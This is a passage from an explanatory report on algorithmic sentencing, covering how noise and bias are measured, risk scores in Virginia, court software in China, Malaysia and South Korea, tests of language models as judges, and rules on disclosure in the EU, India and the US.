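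This model labels a sentence "especially lengthy" if it exceeds the level that 90% of sentences in similar cases should stay below. To set that level, it estimates a spread as well as an average for each combination of facts, because long sentences vary by more months than short ones. With a single margin for everyone, it could fail to flag a five-year sentence in a case where similar defendants got one month.

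Another model then predicts that label from facts that should make no difference, such as the defendant's race, sex and education, the judge's race and sex, the party of the president who appointed the judge, and the court district. It reaches an AUC of 0.64.

The label alone proves little, because a 90% threshold should flag about a tenth of sentences however fair the judges are. The actual share was about 6%, because the model slightly overestimated the spread. The AUC is more informative, because if long sentences were pure chance, nothing could predict them and the AUC would be 0.5. People in the highest-risk fifth received especially lengthy sentences about four times as often as people in the lowest fifth. But only about 12% of the highest fifth received one, so about seven in eight people whom the tool rated high-risk got a sentence in the normal range.

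An AUC of 0.64 doesn't prove that judges were biased. The data leave out the details of plea bargains, which resolve nearly all federal cases, and the court district may stand in for missing facts about the crimes there. The tool could also miss real bias. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that after a change in drug sentencing rules, the recorded drug weight fell just above the threshold for harsher treatment in more cases, especially when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. Their model accepts the recorded weight as a legitimate reason for a long sentence, so it would not flag those sentences.

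Meyer and colleagues suggest that defence lawyers could use the models in plea negotiations, and prisoners could use them to ask for shorter sentences. They also built the tool in the hope that anyone who finds its flaws unacceptable will object equally to risk-assessment tools that rate defendants. Aaron Horowitz, a co-author from the American Civil Liberties Union, told Government Technology, "We're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used."

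Low predictability may be a warning sign. In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, the economist Daniel Chen suggests that when a model predicts a decision badly, the judge may have been close to indifferent, so irrelevant influences could sway the decision. For example, American asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they have just granted one.

Predictions can also be poor because the data omit the decisive facts or because judges hold firm but opposite views. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could capture magistrate judges' decisions, yet the judges sometimes differed substantially over similar defendants. A model that pooled such judges' decisions would predict badly even if none of them was indifferent. Researchers could test Chen's idea by checking whether irrelevant factors have more effect in the least predictable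 cases. Many Chinese sentences of 36 months are easy to predict only because the law sets that minimum, so high predictability is not reassuring either.

### Past sentences as a standard

High accuracy does not support treating the predicted 12 months as the right sentence. In an example from Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a judge would give eight months for a crime when the unbiased sentence is six. A model that copies the bias and predicts eight has a relative accuracy (RA) of 100%, while a model that predicts six has an RA of 75%. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, likewise notes that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has affected the decisions it predicts.

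A more accurate prediction can be worse advice. A model given the judge's name might predict sentences better, but showing a harsh judge a prediction based on that judge's own record would only encourage more harsh sentences. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, therefore reject predictors based on facts like the judge's name as tools for judges.

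Researchers could instead train a model on the sentences that past defendants should have received. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the choice as a dilemma. Real sentences are easy to collect but may be wrong. Ideal sentences would require people to agree on a theory of punishment and judges to apply it to a large number of old cases. If the results differed greatly from what the law prescribes, courts could not use them. The difference could be large, since the penal theorist Andreas von Hirsch held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes, while China's range for serious injury goes up to ten years.

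### Whether a narrower spread is fairer

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare the present system to a lottery and argue for reducing noise even where nobody agrees on the right sentence. A review of their book *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of two people who should each get five years but receive three and seven, so that both sentences are wrong even though their average is right.

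In 2018 the legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposed that a predictor could reduce these differences by showing judges how they and their colleagues had sentenced similar cases. As Ryberg describes the proposal, judges would have to give reasons for their sentences and could set the prediction aside in an unusual case. Each new sentence would then be added to the data.

Chiao expects sentences to cluster more tightly around the same average. Ryberg asks whether that would be an improvement if the average is wrong. Suppose the right sentence is 12 months, and three judges would give 12, 18 and 24. The table shows what happens if each judge moves halfway to their average of 18.

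| | Sentences (months) | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12, 18, 24 | 6 | 60 |
| After | 15, 18, 21 | 6 | 42 |

The defendants still serve the same total of unjustified months, and the one who would have received the right sentence now serves three months too many. But the squared error, which is the measure Kahneman and his co-authors use, falls. It counts 12 extra months for one person as heavily as six extra months for each of four people. Ryberg considers the view that excessive punishment gets worse at an increasing rate, but doubts that anyone could justify it. Whether the change in the table is an improvement depends largely on whether that view is right.

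Ryberg's example also works only if every judge's sentence is at or above the right one. In the earlier example of five judges, the sentences ran from 42 to 60 months and the right sentence was 48. If each judge moved halfway to the group's average of 51, the average error would fall from 5.4 months to 3.6. Moving judges towards their average for a case can leave the average error unchanged, but cannot increase it.

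A supporter of consistency could argue that equal treatment matters even when the level of punishment is wrong. Ryberg answers that equal treatment can't always come first, because one petty thief's 20-year sentence would then justify 20 years for the next. If getting the level right always came first, a tiny improvement in the average sentence would justify any amount of disparity. The two values therefore have to be weighed, and nobody has worked out how. Supporters could also argue that unequal sentences damage trust in the courts, but Ryberg points out that the public may not notice differences that follow no pattern.

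Chiao argues that courts should compare algorithms with present practice, not with an unrealised ideal. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that no one can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal. The example of five judges suggests that a rough idea of the ideal is enough. Anyone who believes that the right sentence lies somewhere between those of the harshest and most lenient judges has a reason to want a narrower spread.

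### The case in front of the judge

Many lawyers object that some of the variation in sentences is just. *The Sentence-O-Matic 1000* (2014), a post on the criminal defence lawyer's blog Simple Justice, quotes a judge named Bennett: "Sentencing requires us to weigh that which cannot be measured." A later post on the blog argues that methods of reducing noise achieve consistency by ignoring differences between people. Kate Stith, a co-author of the study of federal caseloads, and the federal judge José Cabranes objected similarly to the federal guidelines. SuperSummary's study guide to *Noise* quotes their view that "no mechanical solution can satisfy the demands of justice".

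Noise audits address part of this objection. All the candidates in the Polish exam read the same file, so differences between offenders can't explain why the candidates chose different sentences. Bracanovic (2026), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, also argues that the belief that human judgement is irreplaceable may be unfounded, though that paper is about tools that predict reoffending.

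Bex and Prakken raise a narrower objection that the audits don't address. A model's accuracy is a statistic about a class of cases, and it applies to a single case only if nothing else relevant is known about it. If 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian, a man called Giovanni is probably Italian, but not if his surname is Dutch. A judge always knows more about the case than the model uses, so the prediction can't be read as what a typical judge with the whole file would decide.

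Bex and Prakken compare the judge to a bank. A bank that wants to minimise its losses over thousands of loans can sensibly decide by statistics, even though a customer with good points that the statistics ignore wants the bank to consider them. If courts exist to reduce mistakes over many cases, they see no objection in principle to relying on predictions, once someone shows that this reduces mistakes. If courts exist to do justice in each case, a bare prediction is no help to the judge. They think most legal procedures aim to do justice in each case.

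The earlier example of a missing fact shows how far each side is right. Suppose the right sentence is 12 months if the victim struck first and 18 if the defendant did. The dataset doesn't record who struck first, so the model predicts 15 months for everyone. Judges know who struck first, but their inconsistency adds a variance of 5 to their sentences.

| How far judges move towards 15 months | Squared error from ignoring who struck first | Squared error from inconsistency | Total |
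|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A third of the way | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Halfway | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| All the way | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Moving about a third of the way toward the prediction is better than ignoring it, and following it completely is worst. The best weight on the prediction is the judges' share of the total variance, 5 out of 14. Nobody has measured that share for Chinese assault cases. Even a measured share would be an average, so a judge with a very unusual defendant should move less.

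Kahneman and his co-authors also recommend averaging independent judgments. If three judges read the whole file and the court averaged their sentences, the error in this example would fall to about 1.7, because averaging three independent judgments divides their variance by three. The judges would still see every fact in the file, but each sentence would take three times as much judicial work.

Some judges may use the extra facts better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers gave a model extra facts, such as whether the defendant was homeless, it predicted those judges' decisions better but the weaker judges' decisions worse. The sample was small, but this suggests that the better judges were picking out the useful facts. No later outcome shows whether a sentence was right, so a court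 could not identify its best judges this way.

Bex and Prakken conclude that any value a predictor has for a judge comes from its explanation. The legal formula can provide one, because a judge can compare its weights with the reductions in a draft sentence. Bex and Prakken want experiments that test whether such explanations improve judges' decisions, because a test-set score doesn't measure that.

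### When judges see the prediction

Judges may move towards a prediction whether or not they have good reason to. In 2006 Englich and colleagues showed that experienced legal professionals adjusted their sentences towards random numbers, even when they had thrown the dice that produced them. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a similar test on an AI decision model called Jev, whose sentences also mostly rose with the dice total. Judges in Virginia imposed longer sentences on people with higher risk scores, although *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) adds that the judges used the scores less over time.

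When judges move towards the prediction, the model appears more accurate. The table shows the effect for a prediction of 12 months, ignoring clipping except in the first range.

| How far judges move towards 12 months | Average error (months) | RA | 95% of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.7 | 77% | 6 to 19 |
| Halfway | 1.4 | 89% | 9 to 15 |
| All the way | 0 | 100% | 12 |

The model is identical in every row. If 12 months is too harsh, it is as harsh in the last row as in the first, but in the last row every defendant receives it. Bex and Prakken warn that if judges followed the predictions blindly, the predicted decision would tend to become the legally correct one, even if no one could justify it.

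The calculated ceiling would rise too, because researchers estimating noise from the new sentences would find less of it. If judges moved halfway toward the tool's predictions, the threshold for flagging unusual sentences would fall from a gap of 6.8 months to 3.4. A judge who gave 17 months for a good reason would now be flagged, but would not have been before the court adopted the tool.

Retraining on the new sentences, as Chiao proposes, would slow the courts' response to change. Suppose judges' views have shifted and, without the model, they would now give 10 months on average, but the model still predicts 12. Judges who move halfway toward the prediction give 11. After each retraining, the average moves half the remaining distance to 10, first to 10.5 and then to 10.25. If judges always followed the prediction, the sentence would stay at 12 however much their views had changed.

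A court could limit these effects by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the prediction. Researchers could then use the provisional sentences to score and retrain the model, and to measure how far each judge moved after seeing the prediction. But judges who see a prediction in every case will gradually learn what the model usually predicts, so their provisional sentences may drift towards that. Keeping the tool out of a randomly chosen group of courts would give a cleaner comparison.

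## How courts use sentencing software, and with what effect

Courts in China and Malaysia give judges software that compares or recommends sentences, and South Korea's courts plan to develop their own. Most of the evidence on what judges do with algorithmic advice comes from the United States, where the software forecasts reoffending.

### China, Malaysia and South Korea

Chinese courts use programs that find judgments from similar earlier cases and show them to the judge. Some courts also use deviation warnings, in which a program compares the judge's proposed sentence with the sentences in similar cases and raises an alert if the gap is large.

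China's Supreme People's Court set rules for such tools in its December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. AI may not replace a judge's decision, its output is for reference only, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. Users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time.

Judges may need more effort to reject the software's recommendation than to follow it. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2022 that judges who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing. The opinion also lists deviation warnings among the tools for managing courts, next to checks for irregular conduct. A judge who ignores a warning may therefore have to answer to a supervisor, even though the law leaves the sentence to the judge.

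When a court puts a system into use, the opinion calls for an understandable explanation of the system's functions, performance and limits. But the opinion sets no measure of accuracy and gives no error rate. Dai and colleagues' published scores for assault cases come from a research model, so they don't show how often a court's live warnings are right.

In February 2020, the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a tool to help sentence people convicted of drug possession or rape. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by Sarawak's government, built it. The tool recommends a sentence based on the facts of the case, and the judge may reject the recommendation.

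Lawyer Hamid Ismail challenged the tool almost immediately, objecting when a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu consulted it before sentencing his client for possessing a small amount of methamphetamine. His objection was more basic than Eric Loomis's complaint in Wisconsin about a secret formula. Ismail argued that Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code made no provision for AI in court and that using it was unconstitutional. The magistrate used the tool anyway and imposed a 12-month sentence.

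The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, noted that the developers trained the tool only on cases from 2014 to 2019, a small dataset by international standards. They also removed race from the inputs. The judiciary does not appear to have published an error range, so a magistrate can't tell how far sentences in similar cases usually differ from the recommendation.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2022 that judges had followed the tool's recommendation in a third of cases. In the other cases, some judges imposed less, and some imposed more because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far those sentences were from the recommendations. A judge who gives 11 months when the tool recommends 10 has not followed the recommendation, but has come close to it.

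South Korea is still at the planning stage, so there is no output or accuracy figure to examine yet. In December 2025 its Supreme Court adopted a phased Judicial AI Roadmap, which includes improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism. Korean judges can already depart from the sentencing guidelines if they give reasons.

Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had both an engineer and a jurist among its authors, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model. They want courts to start with interpretable models that show how much each fact contributed to a prediction. They also propose predicting guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence separately. This would also make scoring more informative, because guilt is easy to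 predict and could raise a combined score even when predictions of the sentence are poor.

### Virginia's risk scores

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, and judges kept the final say. The guidelines recommended diversion, an alternative to jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders whose scores fell below a cutoff. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, the goal was to divert the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for incarceration. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

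*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just on either side of these cutoffs. Defendants one point apart on the scale have almost the same risk, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation.

| Group | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent offenders just inside the diversion cutoff, compared with those just outside | 6 points lower | About 23% shorter |
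| Sex offenders just above their cutoff, compared with those just below | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Because of the cutoff, two nonviolent offenders with almost the same risk could expect sentences that differed by nearly a quarter.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after Virginia adopted the scores. Among nonviolent offenders, the incarceration rate and the average sentence did not change. Judges gave less time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version of the study (2024) also found that the scores brought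 no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Part of the explanation is that judges' aims in sentencing differed from the tool's purpose. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a person's risk score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length rose by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

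Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether time in prison had made people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out any benefit. They found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Poor prediction was a more serious problem, because even under ideal conditions the forecasts explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The scores could still sort many defendants by risk, but judges may already have known much of this.

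Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. But disparities widened in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

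The policy allowed risk scores for sex offenders only to lengthen sentences, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for this group fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges politically. A judge can face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, and an official low-risk rating helps the judge defend the decision.

Judges might follow a sentence predictor more often than they followed Virginia's scores, because it learns from past sentences and so mostly repeats what they already do. Its predictions would include the leniency that judges show to young defendants, as the Chinese formula does when it takes 20% off the example sentence for youth. But a predictor that mostly repeats existing practice might change little except in courts whose sentences were far from the average.

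### Other evidence on algorithmic advice

The first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court concerned pretrial release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it covered 1,891 cases, and that judges who saw the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. But the rates of wrongly predicted and missed reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. The 70% does not measure the tool's influence, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it.

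Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that incarceration was lower where courts used risk tools. The odds ratio was 0.63, which would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysts rated the evidence as weak. In a laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases.

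This evidence gives little support to the fear that judges will simply follow the software. It doesn't settle whether they would follow software that predicts sentences, because a judge can copy "12 months" straight into a judgment but still has to work out a sentence from a score of 8 out of 10. There seem to be no comparable evaluations of sentence recommendations in China or Malaysia.

### Language models as judges

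Any judge can ask a chatbot for a recommended sentence, so courts don't have to commission a special tool to get one. Researchers have begun to test language models much as earlier researchers tested judges in noise audits.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. Each model sentenced the same case repeatedly. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. According to the abstract, this suggests that models can sentence more accurately than people when properly prompted.

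That conclusion depends on using the judges' average as the benchmark. A model that has roughly learned what judges usually impose will be closer to that average than most individual judges are, whether or not the average is right. The test also covered only two cases.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study with real cases, found that models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. They were also consistent across repeated runs and between different models. But a strong correlation means only that cases with longer court sentences tend to get longer predictions, and every prediction could still be months off.

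Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, obtained much worse results with Chinese cases. They changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time in 1,100 judgments, such as the defendant's wealth or whether the court broadcast the trial, and gave the resulting 177,100 versions to 16 language models. The main test used a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. On average, changing the detail changed the model's output in more than 15% of cases.

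This count treats a change of one month like a change of five years, so it doesn't show how large the changes were. Some changes may also have nothing to do with the detail, because models can give different answers to identical text even at a temperature of 0. But many of the changes consistently went in one direction. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, for example, women generally got shorter sentences, and a rural household registration tended to bring longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in courts.

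The models also predicted the real sentences poorly. Their average error was about 65 months, more than twice the width of the sentencing range for a minor injury. The average percentage error was 219%, which is a relative accuracy (RA) of −119%. For the average to be that high, many of the predictions must have been far too long.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so today's best models may do better. But Hu, Xue and colleagues found that newer or larger models were not clearly fairer. More accurate models tended to show more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' patterns more closely.

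### Rewording a case, and arguing it better

Other tests had models answer legal questions instead of choosing a sentence. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on 500 questions about who should win a case, asking each model every question 20 times. The share of questions with unstable answers ranged from 10.6% to 50.4% across the models. In the unstable cases, a model gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next.

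If the three models had been unstable independently, about 11 or 12 questions would have been unstable for all of them. The actual number was 24, and ten of those involved criminal matters. So part of the instability seems to come from the questions themselves, some of which may be close calls for any reader.

Wording mattered even more. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested how 15 models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal language in 138 scenarios, phrasing each question nine ways. In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model's answer changed with at least one of the phrasings. A single odd answer among the nine is enough to count as a change, but a court still could not safely assume that two clerks who asked the same question in their own words would get the same answer.

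Models may also react to the same fact in opposite ways. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), language models acting as jurors rated cases before and after reading the defendant's statement. In 25 selected cases, the statements made GPT-5 Mini more lenient on average and GPT-5.5 more severe. Human readers also became somewhat more severe, often because they took remorse as evidence of guilt.

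Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. The finding that attracted most attention was that stronger advocates had a large advantage before AI judges. Scottish Legal News reported it on 9 June 2026 under the headline *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*.

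1. Four language models acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all.
2. For each trial, a program picked a case at random and gave each side an argument from a different advocate.
3. Twenty judge models, or versions of the same model with different settings, read the facts and both arguments and named the winner.

Because each advocate argued either side at random, the merits of the cases should even out. A judge model that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the distance from that result:

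persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who faced each other in n trials. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, persuadability is 0.25, the difference between a 75% win rate and 50%.

The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. Larger models were generally harder to sway.

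Suttle and Lillis point out that low persuadability is not always a good sign, because a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also split its decisions evenly. In the contest between the strongest and weakest advocates, the least persuadable judge was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, one of the smallest models tested.

Suttle and Lillis also gave every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. If strong advocates won because they thought of better points, the summaries should have helped the weaker ones catch up. Average persuadability generally changed by less than three percentage points, which suggests that presentation accounted for much of the advantage.

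The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show that models are easier to sway than people. It also concerned who should win an appeal, and sentence lengths may be harder or easier to influence. But if the effect carries over to sentencing, a defendant who can afford a better lawyer, or better software, would get a shorter sentence from an AI judge.

### Whether one kind of noise replaces another

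Language models would probably remove some of the inconsistency that audits have found among judges. If every court used one model with the same instructions, no defendant would face a harsher or more lenient judge than any other. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment first run on human judges and found that a language model followed precedent more accurately than they had. The model behaved much like law students, and the paper does not settle whether this made it a better or worse judge.

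New differences in sentencing could replace the old ones. If courts chose different models, defendants would again face something like level noise and pattern noise, as the opposite reactions of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.5 suggest. A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt, which is the equivalent of occasion noise. The wording of the prompt adds a source of noise that human judges don't have in the same form.

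A court could easily reduce some of the variation between runs by running the model many times and taking the majority answer. If a model favours one side in 70% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will favour that side about 97% of the time. But the majority vote makes a 70–30 split look nearly certain, so a court that used it should also report the split.

Running the model repeatedly would not reduce the effect of a lawyer's persuasiveness, because every run would use the same argument. Nor would it correct a bias in the model, which would then affect every defendant in the country. Current evidence doesn't show whether total noise would be lower than with judges. A fair test would give the same cases to judges and models, with several lawyers writing the arguments and several clerks writing the prompts, and compare how much the sentences vary.

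### Rules and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Software that advises judges by predicting sentences would almost certainly qualify. The Act's requirements for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

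The Act will then require providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions that go to the court. People must be able to oversee the system and disregard its output. Courts will have to tell people when they use such a system in decisions about them, and those people may ask for an explanation of its role. The Act does not require anyone to give the defendant the accuracy figure.

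The Act doesn't prescribe a measure for sentence predictors. A provider could therefore declare 95% on RA with discretion without reporting a constant guess's score or how much of the remaining error comes from judges' disagreement. There may also be a gap for deviation warnings, because the Act exempts some systems that only detect departures from earlier decision patterns and don't influence a finished human assessment without proper review. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

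Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity remain lawful.

India's Supreme Court published much stricter draft regulations for consultation on 3 June 2026, which rawveg (2026) describes in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. They would ban AI from deciding cases, passing sentence, or scoring any kind of risk, including reoffending and eligibility for bail. No authority could relax these bans. Courts could still use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research. The question of disclosing a sentence predictor's accuracy would hardly arise, because judges could not use one to sentence.

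American rules vary by state, and most concern risk-assessment tools. An online appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists states that use risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Idaho, Oregon and, for sex offenders, Colorado. Since the Loomis case, Wisconsin has required a written warning that describes the limits of COMPAS but gives no error rate.

California goes further for decisions about release before trial, with a 2019 law that requires pretrial agencies using a risk tool to validate it at least every three years and publish the results. Idaho opened the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection the same year, and barred companies from using trade secrecy to withhold them. Neither law covers software that recommends a prison term.

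Interim guidance issued for federal courts in 2025 cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI but does not require a published accuracy score. None of the rules described here requires anyone to estimate the highest accuracy a sentence predictor could reach, or to show judges the range of sentences that courts impose in similar cases.
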